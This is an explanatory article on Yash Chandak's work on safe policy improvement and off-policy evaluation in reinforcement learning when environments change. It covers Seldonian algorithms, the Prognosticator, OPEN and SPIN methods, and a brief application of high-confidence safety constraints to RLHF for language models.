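# Yash Chandak's work on safe reinforcement learning in changing environments

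## Chandak's career and the safety framework he built on

Yash Chandak is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his co-authors published several papers on whether a clinic or an online shop, for example, can guarantee that a new decision rule will not make things worse, using only records collected under the current rule. His doctoral supervisor had already developed methods for making such guarantees when the environment stays the same. Chandak studied what happens to these guarantees when patients, customers or machines change.

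Chandak received his bachelor's degree from the Vellore Institute of Technology in Chennai in 2017 and moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Philip Thomas supervised his master's degree (2020) and PhD (2022). During those years he did two internships at Adobe Research in San Jose and one at Google DeepMind in London. He then did a postdoc with Emma Brunskill at Stanford, and in 2024 he joined Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. His website's home page still places him at Stanford, but its "about" page lists him on Cohere's technical staff. The "about" page is more current, since *Command A* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, lists him among the team.

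### Policies, returns and the assumption that nothing changes

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the program that makes decisions) is in some state, takes an action, gets a reward and moves to another state. The probabilities of that reward and that move depend only on the current state and action. Insulin dosing is a recurring example in this literature. The state includes the patient's blood glucose, the action is a dose before a meal, and the reward is higher the closer the glucose stays to a healthy level. One run from start to finish, such as one day, is an episode.

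A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The return of an episode is the total reward, usually discounted:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an early one. Luck affects any single return, so comparing two policies means comparing their performance J, the average return each produces. Chandak's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (2022), uses a slightly more general model in which the agent sees an observation that depends on the state rather than the state itself, but these definitions still apply.

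Most of this work assumes stationarity, which means that a given action in a given state always has the same distribution of consequences. The assumption is so familiar that, as Chandak remarks, authors often do not mention it. In practice, algorithms rely on it in one of two forms. Either every episode starts afresh from one fixed distribution, independently of the episode before, or the process runs continuously and settles into a long-run distribution of states. Neither form holds for a person with diabetes. Yesterday's insulin affects this morning's glucose, so the days are not independent, and the body ages, so there is no stable long-run distribution.

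Chandak grants that treating aging as a hidden part of the state may describe the problem adequately, but he argues that it doesn't help solve it. In such a model, the rate at which the body absorbs glucose is an unobserved variable and the patient's whole life is one long episode, so the rules are fixed again. But the algorithms that search for a good policy still need fresh independent episodes or a long-run distribution, and a patient never returns to a past age. Knowing the hidden variable's value would not remove that difficulty.

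His own model is therefore a sequence of decision processes M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, one for each episode, and performance becomes J(π, i), the expected return of policy π in episode i. The change from one process to the next is passive if only outside causes drive it, as when shoppers' tastes follow the seasons. The probability of going from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ then does not depend on what the agent did in episode i. Change is active if the agent's actions drive it, and hybrid if both the agent's actions and outside causes do. For example, change is hybrid when a social media platform's recommendations reinforce its users' partisan leanings while outside political events also shift them.

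### Judging a policy from another policy's data

The first problem, whether or not the environment changes, is to estimate how well a policy that has never been run would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation, and Chandak's methods do it with importance sampling.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 2. The behavior policy β, which collected the data, picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A proposed new policy would pick each with probability 0.5, so its true performance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If ten episodes under β include eight with A and two with B, their average reward is 12/10 = 1.2. This is a fair estimate of β's performance but a poor estimate of the new policy's, because β picks B less often than the new policy would.

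Weighting each episode by its importance ratio ρ corrects the estimate. This ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under β, so it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The eight A's contribute 8 × 0.625 × 1 = 5 and the two B's contribute 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10. Dividing the total of 15 by the ten episodes gives the correct value of 1.5.

This works in general because multiplying by π/β replaces β's probability of choosing the action with π's. In a multi-step episode, ρ is the product of the ratios at each step. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under either policy, so the method doesn't need a model of how the patient or customer will respond. It does need β to give some chance to every action the new policy might take, because reweighting can't provide evidence about an action that never occurs.

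The sample in the example happened to contain exactly the expected number of B's. With one B instead of two, the estimate falls to about 1.06, and with three it rises to about 1.94. Estimating the new policy's performance from β's data takes about twelve times as many episodes as running the new policy would for the same precision. The problem gets worse in longer episodes because the ratios multiply. The average of ρ² is about 1.56 for a single choice of this kind and about 87 for a chain of ten. Chandak says his own methods inherit this weakness, since the mean squared error can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

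An estimate this noisy isn't enough reason to replace a policy that works. If the new policy comes out at 1.9 and the old one at 1.2, the difference may come only from an extra B or two. Any guarantee about the switch must account for the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Seldonian algorithms

The safety framework Chandak built on comes from his supervisor's group. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) begin *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* with how people normally design a machine learning algorithm. They write down an objective, such as small prediction errors, and have the algorithm search a set of allowed solutions for the one that scores best. A user who wants to rule out some harm can add a penalty to the objective, but must then work out how heavily to weight it against everything else. The user can instead exclude harmful solutions from the allowed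 set, but identifying them requires knowing the distribution the data came from, which is usually unknown.

Their alternative is to place the requirement on the algorithm. Let D be the data, a the algorithm and a(D) the solution it returns. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behavior, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a failure rate α. The algorithm must then satisfy

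Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

An algorithm is called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it keeps the probability of returning an unacceptable solution to at most α while trying to score well on the ordinary objective. This probability is over datasets: if many people each ran the algorithm on their own independent dataset, at most a fraction α of them, on average, would get an unacceptable solution. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a given policy misbehaves, so if the algorithm did return an unacceptable policy, that policy would be unacceptable every day it ran.

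In reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues let the user score whole episodes and define g as the initial policy's expected score minus the new policy's. If an episode scores −1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, for example, keeping g at or below zero means the new policy is expected to cause harm no more often than the initial one. The user must be able to recognize the harm after it happens but doesn't need to know how often any policy would cause it.

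Algorithms of this type usually split the data in two. The algorithm searches one portion for a candidate, using any method, and then uses the other for a safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found." The split matters because a search through thousands of policies will turn up some that look safe by luck, which can only be detected with data that wasn't used in the search.

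The proof of the guarantee is short. The algorithm fails only if it returns a candidate whose true g is above zero, and it returns a candidate only when the upper bound on g is at or below zero. So in every failure the true g is above its upper bound, which happens with probability at most α if the bound is valid.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe, assuming the user can keep the existing policy. An algorithm that always returned it would therefore meet the safety constraint but be useless. The useful thing to know about a particular Seldonian algorithm is how much data it needs before it can return a solution.

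The early experiments were encouraging. Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. Two Seldonian versions of regression kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. They also ran 200 simulated trials of a program that adjusts insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized such lows. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

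The paper that introduced the framework sets out its limits at the start. The framework does not address how to give machines morality or human-like values, and it does not protect against harms the user never thought of, because someone has to write g, the function that measures undesirable behavior.

The diabetes experiment has another limit, the one that matters most for Chandak. It counts each day as one outcome, and the confidence bound treats the days as repeated draws from the same source. If the patient's body is changing, a policy can pass the test on last year's days and fail on next month's. Chandak cites this practice of treating each day as an episode when he explains why stationarity fails. He kept the rest of the framework. In his thesis, an algorithm is safe if it guarantees, with high confidence, that it will change the current policy only when doing so would increase the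 expected discounted return in the future. In the notation above, g becomes J(π_safe, i) − J(π_c, i), where π_safe is the existing trusted policy, π_c is the candidate, and i is an episode that has not happened yet. His algorithm SPIN tests that difference, and other papers of his put bounds on the variance and the whole distribution of returns.

This idea of safety is narrower than the usual one. It covers only what the reward measures, and it assumes the existing policy is good enough to serve as the standard.

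### The same test on language models

Thomas's group has since applied the framework to chatbots. Developers usually train language models to behave well using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. In the terms used here, the language model is the policy, a prompt is the situation, and the answer is the action. Each episode has one step, so reward and return are the same.

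Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train two scoring models, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, did this too and required the average cost to stay below a threshold, but gave no guarantee that it would. Chittepu and colleagues add the Seldonian machinery, with g as the model's average cost minus the threshold. During the candidate search they maximize reward under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate has a good chance of passing later. The safety test then scores answers to held-back prompts and computes the bound

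U = mean + t × s/√m

where m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen α. Importance sampling has no part in this. A language model can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the results, which is a luxury that insulin dosing does not offer.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, they ran 30 trials on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and found no failures. This is consistent with the promised 10% limit but is only weak evidence for it, because even if the trials were fully independent, zero failures in 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping a bad model. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, they held back 4,000 samples for the test and tightened the threshold in steps from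 0 to −12. Safe RLHF produced an unsafe model at the two strictest settings, while the new method produced none at any setting, though each result comes from a single trial.

The new method improved safety without reducing helpfulness. On 100 unseen prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, its answers were more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. They were more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

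The guarantee depends on the cost model, because that model's scores define "harm". Chittepu and colleagues train it only on which of two answers is worse. Adding the same constant to every score would leave that training objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't determine where zero lies, and a threshold of zero has no settled meaning. Safe RLHF's training included extra terms that pushed harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down, but the new method drops them. The constraint also applies to the average score, so it permits some very harmful answers if enough others are harmless.

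The proof also assumes that the prompts people send after deployment come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, because harmful requests that were once rare can become common and users rephrase their requests to get around a model's refusals, but they leave the problem to future work. Chandak studies this same problem of changing conditions, though here some of the change comes from people trying to break the system.

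*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far to move toward an optimized one, and aims to keep the expected loss within a tolerance that the user sets. A Seldonian algorithm instead limits the probability of returning a policy whose expected loss is too high. The expected loss in *Conformal Policy Control* is an average over datasets, so it can stay within the tolerance even if some datasets lead to a policy that exceeds it, provided that others lead to policies far enough below it. Prinster and colleagues argue that old data can stand in for new data once reweighted, but they note in a footnote that the environment must be stationary.

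## Forecasting how a policy will perform in a changing environment

If the environment could change in any way, past data would not help predict the next episode, so every forecasting method has to assume something about how it changes. Chandak's first method, Prognosticator, assumes that outside causes drive the change and that every policy's performance changes smoothly over time. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) use it in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* to search for the policy with the best predicted future performance, rather than the best past performance.

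The idea of forecasting came from Chandak's supervisor, Thomas, who with four co-authors had already treated off-policy evaluation as time series prediction in the 2017 paper *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. Their approach could only forecast how a given policy would perform, and Prognosticator adds a procedure for finding a better one.

### Fitting a trend to past performance

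Prognosticator starts from the records of k past episodes, including the probability with which the policy in use at the time chose each action. For any proposed policy π, importance sampling turns each episode's record into an estimate of J(π, i), the performance π would have had in episode i. The version used here multiplies each reward only by the importance ratios up to that step, because later actions can't have affected it. The result is a series of k numbers, however complicated the environment is.

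The next step is to fit a curve to those numbers by least squares and read off its value at episode k + 1. With a hat marking an estimate, the forecast works out as a weighted sum of the past:

Ĵ(π, k+1) = w₁Ĵ(π, 1) + w₂Ĵ(π, 2) + … + w_kĴ(π, k)

The weights depend on the type of curve and the episode numbers, but not on the scores. For a straight line through five episodes, the weights for forecasting episode 6 are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Here is what they do to three invented policies:

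| Policy | Scores in episodes 1 to 5 | Average | Forecast for episode 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 6 |

Policy A has the best average but the worst forecast. Policy C scored below A in every episode, yet its forecast is higher. A method that gives every past episode a weight of zero or more could never rank C above A, whether it averages all the episodes or favors recent ones. The ranking is possible here because some weights are negative. Scoring one point higher in episode 5 raises the forecast by 0.8, but scoring one point higher in episode 1 flattens a rising line and lowers the forecast by 0.4.

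Finally, Prognosticator adjusts the policy's parameters along the gradient of the forecast, the direction that raises it fastest. This gradient is a sum of the gradients of the past estimates, with the same weights. The oldest episodes have negative weights, so the update moves toward policies that would have done worse in them. A low score in an old episode helps a policy only because, next to a higher recent score, it indicates improvement. The agent then runs the updated policy for a few episodes, adds them to the record and repeats. If frequent updates are impractical, it can maximize the average forecast over all the episodes until the next update.

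Extrapolation amplifies noise. If the five estimates have independent errors of equal variance, their average has 0.2 times the variance of a single estimate, and the straight-line forecast has 1.1 times. The basic version of the method, Pro-OLS, uses ordinary least squares. Because importance sampling is already noisy, Chandak and colleagues also offer Pro-WLS, which fits the curve to the returns that actually occurred and weights each episode's squared error by its importance ratio. Episodes that π would rarely produce therefore barely affect the curve. Pro-WLS has lower variance but introduces some bias.

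They also prove that the method still works if the environment doesn't change. The weights add up to 1, so if π's true performance is the same in every episode, the Pro-OLS forecast is correct on average. Pro-WLS can be biased, but both versions converge to the true value as episodes accumulate. The proofs assume that the estimates from different episodes are independent, and they give no comparable guarantee for an environment that does change. There, the forecast's accuracy is limited by how well the chosen family of curves matches the real trend.

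### Three simulated environments

Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator in three simulations whose speed of change they could adjust. In the first, a recommender system offers one of five items to a user whose interests rise and fall in seasonal cycles. In the second, an agent has 15 steps to reach a goal whose position drifts. In the third, an agent doses insulin for a simulated patient whose insulin sensitivity and other traits swing back and forth between two settings. The fitted curves were sums of cosine waves, which can follow bends that a straight line can't.

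Chandak and his coauthors compared Prognosticator with two ways of adapting online. ONPG fine-tunes the policy on only the newest data, while FTRL-PG maximizes performance over all the data. When the environment didn't change, FTRL-PG did best on the recommender and moving-goal tasks, as expected, since old data were then as good as new. As the environment changed faster, both baselines fell behind both versions of Prognosticator, and FTRL-PG did especially badly on the moving-goal task.

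The diabetes problem was harder because doses are continuous, which makes importance ratios far more variable. Pro-OLS did no better than FTRL-PG because it couldn't pick out the trend reliably. Pro-WLS performed well at every speed of change because it reduces this variance.

The reported results are for the best of 2,000 combinations of settings per algorithm in each domain, with 30 trials per combination (10 for diabetes). All the algorithms were tuned this way, so the comparison between them is fair, but a clinic can't test 2,000 combinations on a patient's future treatment and then choose the best. One especially important setting is how much Prognosticator rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. It does this because a nearly deterministic policy stops exploring and makes later importance ratios become very large. Too much of this reward slows adaptation, and too little lets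 the policy overfit the forecast. The choice of curve also matters. Straight lines did poorly on the recommender, while cosine waves and polynomials did well. Two of the three environments also changed in regular cycles, which suits cosine waves.

### When the agent's own actions cause the change

Prognosticator covers only passive change, which the agent's actions don't affect. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) extends forecasting to active and hybrid change, where the agent's actions play a part. The paper illustrates the difference with a robot that does a task once a day. Walking gives a return of 8 and running gives 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return for both walking and running.

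Suppose each day of running cuts later returns by 5%. On any given day, running still earns a quarter more than walking would, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will choose to run every day. After ten days, running and walking have each earned about 80. After 20 days, running has earned about 128 and walking 160.

Past data can also mislead someone who only wants to evaluate walking. If the robot mostly ran while the data were collected, the estimates of what walking would have earned fall from day to day, and a curve fitted to them will keep falling. But a robot that switched to walking would stop wearing out, so the forecast should use the trend that the new policy would cause rather than the one caused by the old policy.

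Their algorithm, OPEN ("off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains"), assumes that the environment may change but the way it changes stays the same. They call this higher-order stationarity. More exactly, the probability distribution of π's performance in the next episode depends only on π's performance in this episode and on which policy the agent runs now. The robot satisfies this assumption because, whatever the date, if walking would earn 7.6 today, it will earn 7.6 tomorrow after a day of walking and 7.22 after a day of running.

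This assumption allows sudden jumps that follow a pattern, so in that respect it is looser than Prognosticator's assumption of smooth change. One past value isn't always enough to predict the next, because a performance that rises and falls like a wave passes through the same level in both directions. Conditioning on two or more past values can resolve that. No number of past values can predict the failure in Chandak and colleagues' own counterexample, a motor that degrades without visible effect until it breaks.

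### Correcting the record twice

OPEN has to learn how π's performance in one episode leads to its performance in the next when π itself is running. Importance sampling already corrects the performance estimate within each episode, and OPEN applies a second importance ratio to correct the estimate of how performance changes between episodes.

The robot example shows why this works. Suppose the behavior policy makes the robot run with probability 0.8 and walk with probability 0.2, while the policy under evaluation always makes it walk. Starting from a new robot, walking will be worth 7.6 tomorrow if the robot runs today and 8 if it walks. The plain average over the data is 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.68, which wrongly makes walking appear to be getting worse. The importance ratio for today is 0 if the robot ran and 1/0.2 = 5 if it walked. Multiplying tomorrow's estimate by today's ratio before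 averaging gives 0.8 × 0 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 5 × 8 = 8, the correct value. Chandak and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumption if the importance ratios are bounded. The second ratio is unnecessary if the change is known to be passive, and it equals 1 if the policy under evaluation also collected the data.

What remains looks like a simple regression of each episode's performance on the previous one's. The difficulty is that nobody observes the true performance, only noisy estimates of it. Noise in the quantity being predicted averages out with enough data, but noise in the input does not. With a straight line through the origin, the fitted slope tends toward

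true slope × S / (S + N)

where S is the average squared performance and N is the average squared error of the estimates. If the robot always runs, the true slope is 0.95. If N is as large as S, which is quite possible with importance sampling, the regression settles on 0.475, and a robot that loses 5% a day appears to lose more than half. Collecting more data only makes the wrong answer more precise.

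Economists and statisticians handle this problem with an instrument, an extra variable that is correlated with the input but not with the input's noise. OPEN uses the estimate from the episode before. It first predicts Ĵ(π, i) from Ĵ(π, i−1), which filters out much of the noise, and then uses that prediction as the input for explaining episode i + 1. In the linear case the two stages reduce to a single ratio:

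slope = Σ Ĵ(π, i−1) × ρᵢĴ(π, i+1) / Σ Ĵ(π, i−1) × Ĵ(π, i)

Here, the denominator multiplies the errors of two different episodes, and those products average out to zero. This holds even though events in one episode can shape the next, because importance sampling estimates π's performance correctly on average in whatever environment episode i−1 leaves behind. An ordinary regression would instead have the square of Ĵ(π, i) in the denominator, so the error would be squared and always add a positive amount.

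Under these assumptions, and provided that consecutive estimates are correlated, Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimated slope converges to the true one when both regression stages are linear. Their proof covers forecasts from one past episode. The version they tested conditions on 400 past episodes and uses different instruments, because the previous estimate alone was too weakly correlated with the next. The proof does not cover this version, and they leave the extension for future work.

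### How well OPEN forecasts

The experiments simulated four domains: the robot, a car whose engine weakens more the faster it drives, the diabetes patient, and a fleet of four air ambulances serving 34 zones of a conflict region. Change is active for the robot and the car, passive for the patient, and hybrid for the ambulances, which wear out with use while the rate of urgent calls rises and falls. Each algorithm received 2,000 episodes from a behavior policy and predicted how another policy would perform over the next 200. Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials for each algorithm at each speed of change and used the average of 30 simulated futures as the true performance.

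Weighted importance sampling, which ignores change, worked well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change sped up. Pro-WLS captured the trend better but did worse than OPEN, as one would expect where actions cause the change. OPEN also did better in the diabetes domain, which was less expected because the change there was passive, the kind Pro-WLS was designed for. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the cosine waves Pro-WLS fits to past performance. With too few waves the curve misses the trend, and with too many it fits the past closely but extrapolates poorly. OPEN, which forecasts each episode from the ones before it, was less sensitive to such choices.

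OPEN has lower bias but higher variance. Its mean squared error was sometimes large when the environment changed quickly, and a weak instrument makes this worse because it brings the denominator of the slope close to zero. The variance matters for safety because OPEN gives a single number with no confidence interval. According to the appendix, using OPEN as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible", and a practitioner may have to choose between methods that give confidence intervals but assume stationarity and OPEN, which handles change but gives no intervals.

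### Later work on evaluation under drift

Part of that gap can be closed if the aim is to estimate how a policy performs now rather than forecast how it will perform. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) consider the case where old data is plentiful, the new sample is small, and the dates of change are known. They use the old data only to build a model that predicts rewards. They then measure the model's errors on the new sample and use those errors, weighted by importance sampling, to correct the estimate. If customers' tastes have changed, the model predicts badly and the estimate gets noisier, but the correction keeps it unbiased. A further regression on the new sample rescales the predictions, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

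This estimator has a confidence interval whose coverage approaches the stated level in large samples. On film ratings split into 60-day periods, the 95% intervals had the desired coverage. Intervals from estimators that simply pooled new and older data did not, even when they added only one earlier period. Liu and colleagues predict the next period's value by fitting a curve to their estimates, as Prognosticator does. This usually gave the lowest error of the methods they compared. But they prove the interval valid only for the current period's value, and testing a future policy requires an interval for the next period's value.

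Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) challenge Prognosticator most directly in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*. They argue that a curve whose only input is the date extrapolates badly, and that splitting a limited dataset into many periods makes each period's estimate too noisy. Their estimator, OPFV, uses features of time that recur, such as the day of the week. To predict how a policy will perform on a Saturday, it gives weight to past Saturdays and uses a reward model to account for whatever the day of the week does not explain. Narrower categories reduce bias but increase variance, because fewer past days match, and OPFV can use the data to choose among them.

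On logs from the video app Kuaishou, they trained policies on about a month of data and judged them on the following month by the share of a recommended video that users watched. Prognosticator's policy scored 1.39, against 1.60 for OPFV using the day of the week and 1.67 for OPFV with tuned categories. Even a regression method that ignores change scored higher than Prognosticator, at 1.48. The differences are small relative to the noise, however. Standard deviations over the ten runs were around 0.6 for Prognosticator and OPFV, so the gap of 0.28 between Prognosticator and the best version of OPFV is only about one standard error if the runs were independent.

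Shimizu and colleagues also describe Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change, although Chandak's paper restricts it to smooth change. Their synthetic test has eight seasons, each with its own effect on rewards, so rewards can jump between seasons, which Prognosticator wasn't designed to handle. When they made the seasonal pattern weak, all the estimators performed about equally well. Their results support using a calendar pattern where one exists, but don't show which method handles slow drift better. OPFV also doesn't address the robot's problem, because it is designed for settings where rewards depend on the time, the situation and the current action but not on earlier actions.

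Much current work on comparing policies still either leaves out drift or makes strong assumptions about it. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lets analysts check the evidence repeatedly as data arrive, but it assumes that each policy's value is constant over time and lists novelty and fatigue among the reasons this assumption may fail. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) includes tests on drifting simulated data, but in those tests it reweights old observations using the true rate of drift, which a hospital or shop would have to estimate.

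## Testing a new policy before it replaces a safe one

A forecast alone doesn't tell a clinic whether to change a patient's treatment. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, put confidence bounds around the forecast and built a safety test on them. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.) Their algorithm, SPIN, is a Seldonian algorithm whose guarantee concerns a future episode i:

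Pr(J(a(D), i) ≥ J(π_safe, i)) ≥ 1 − α

Here a(D) is the policy that SPIN chooses from the data D. With probability at least 1 − α, that policy will do no worse in episode i than the safe policy would. Because episode i is in the future, SPIN has to forecast the safe policy's performance as well as the new policy's. For example, a doctor's original prescription may be losing its effect as the patient's body changes, and the guarantee only compares the new treatment with how well the original would work by then.

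### Why slow change in the environment is not enough

An obvious way to make the future predictable is to assume that the environment's rules change only slightly between episodes. Earlier researchers usually did this with Lipschitz conditions, which cap the size of each change. Let ε_P be the cap on the change in next-state probabilities, summed over all states, and ε_R the cap on the change in expected reward. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's performance can move between one episode and the next by at most

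L = γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

With a discount γ of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, and changes of 0.01 in both the probabilities and the rewards, the first term is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99 and the second is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so L is 100. Returns lie between −100 and 100. For these small changes, the bound therefore allows performance to move by half its possible range in one episode, and after two episodes it excludes no possible return.

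Chandak and colleagues call this bound tight, but their example sets γ to 0, which removes the first term, so it doesn't show that performance could move by 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the exact maximum for this kind of comparison. Rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 67 for the same numbers, or a third of the range. In their worst case, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and never leaves it, so its return is 100. After the change, the state gives a reward of 0.99, and at each step the agent has a 0.5% chance of moving permanently to a state that gives −1. Because so many steps count at this discount, that small chance adds up, and the expected return falls to about 33. Even with the smaller number, slow change in the rules doesn't guarantee slow change in performance.

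SPIN instead assumes directly that performance is smooth. For every policy π, the performance J(π, i) must be a weighted sum of known functions of the episode number i, such as sine and cosine waves. The policy's actual average result in a particular episode may scatter around that curve, as long as the scatter averages zero and is independent across episodes. The weights can differ between policies, and nobody needs to know them or the distribution of the scatter in advance. Restricting the curve to a horizontal line gives the usual assumption of stationarity.

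A Lipschitz condition links each episode only to its neighbors, whereas a single curve through all the episodes lets even old ones help predict the next one. This requires the right functions to be on the list beforehand. Since the list is finite and the episodes keep coming, the trend must also have some lasting overall pattern, such as a regular cycle. In a blog post with the paper's title, Chandak lists what smooth performance implies about the environment's own rules as an open question.

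### How SPIN decides

SPIN runs its current policy for a few episodes, then splits the new data between its training and test sets. It uses the training set to search for a candidate policy, using Prognosticator's importance-sampled estimates and fitted curves. The search maximizes the lower confidence bound on average performance over the next few episodes rather than the forecast itself, because a policy with a higher lower bound is more likely to pass the test. SPIN would therefore choose a policy with a forecast of 8 and a lower bound of 7 over one with a forecast of 10 and a lower bound of 4.

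The safety test uses only the test set. SPIN computes a lower bound on the candidate's future performance and an upper bound on the safe policy's, each with a failure probability of α/2. If the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound, SPIN deploys the candidate. Otherwise it runs the safe policy again. SPIN can switch to a worse policy only if at least one bound is wrong, and the probability of that is at most α if the bounds fail no more often than stated. The cycle then repeats with new data.

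This is a strict test. If the two forecasts had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size and α were 5%, the candidate would need to lead by about 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of the difference would require about 2.3. SPIN will therefore reject some policies that are better than the safe one.

### The wild bootstrap

The test requires valid bounds, but Chandak and colleagues knew of no existing way to put a confidence interval around this kind of forecast. The environment runs through its history only once, often with a single episode at each stage, so there are no repeated runs from which to measure the uncertainty. Importance sampling occasionally produces huge estimates. The size of the errors also varies between episodes, partly because the data came from different behavior policies.

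An ordinary t-interval handles this badly because it assumes that regression errors are normally distributed with constant variance. Its coverage would still become accurate with enough data, but slowly. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the gap between its stated and actual coverage, while the same increase can, at best, cut the gap for bootstrap intervals to an eighth.

Bootstrap methods create artificial datasets from the real one and measure how much the estimate varies among them. The most familiar kind draws episodes at random with replacement, which makes no sense when the episode numbers are a fixed sequence. Other kinds shuffle the errors among episodes, which requires all episodes to be equally noisy, or resample whole blocks of time, which requires that nothing changed between blocks. The wild bootstrap keeps each error in its own episode and only flips its sign at random.

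Suppose the estimated performances of a policy in five episodes are 4, 7, 5, 8 and 11, and the fitted curve is a straight line:

| | Episodes 1 to 5 | Forecast for episode 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 4, 7, 5, 8, 11 | 11.5 |
| Fitted line | 4, 5.5, 7, 8.5, 10 | 11.5 |
| Residuals (estimate minus line) | 0, 1.5, −2, −0.5, 1 | |
| New record, signs flipped in episodes 2 and 5 | 4, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 10.2 |
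| New record, sign flipped in episode 4 | 4, 7, 5, 9, 11 | 12.0 |

Each new record is the fitted line plus the residuals, with the signs of some residuals flipped. Refitting the line to each record gives a new forecast, and the forecasts range from 9.9 to 13.1 across all possible sign patterns. With k episodes there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, and SPIN draws 500 of them for a safety test.

One could read the bounds straight off the sorted forecasts, and SPIN does so during the candidate search, where speed matters more than accuracy. For the safety test it takes an extra step. It divides each new forecast's distance from the original forecast by a standard error computed from the same artificial record. The quantiles of these ratios, written t*, replace the ones that a t-interval would take from Student's distribution:

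lower bound = forecast − (upper quantile of t*) × standard error

The upper bound uses the lower quantile in the same way. Flipping signs preserves the size of each episode's error, so a noisy episode stays noisy. But it removes any skew in the errors, and importance sampling errors are often skewed.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the coverage of these intervals approaches the stated level as the number of episodes grows without limit. Besides smooth performance, the proof assumes that the fitted curves are sine and cosine waves, that the behavior policies gave every action at least some minimum probability, and that records from different episodes are independent. The last assumption is a problem for an algorithm that runs in a loop, because earlier records determine which policy collects later ones.

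### Results in two simulations

The two simulations, a seasonal recommender system and a changing diabetes patient, resemble those in Prognosticator's tests. In the recommender, the safe policy offers products in proportion to how rewarding they were at the start. The diabetes simulation is an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy there sets the insulin dose from the patient's blood glucose and the size of the meal, using two adjustable numbers. The safe policy starts with values close to the best ones for the patient's initial condition. As the patient's body changes, performance may not follow SPIN's curves exactly, so the diabetes simulation also tests SPIN when its smoothness assumption holds only roughly.

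Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with an earlier Seldonian algorithm that tests average past performance and so assumes stationarity. They set α to 5% and ran 1,000 hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm, speed of change and domain, with ten trials per setting for the recommender and one for diabetes. They report averages over all the settings, whereas for Prognosticator they reported results for the best one.

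The recommender results below also include a version of the method that forecasts but has no safety test, added after a reviewer asked about it. A speed of 0 means the environment does not change, and gains over the safe policy are normalized.

| Recommender | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN: violations | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Assumes stationarity: violations | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
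| No safety test: violations | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
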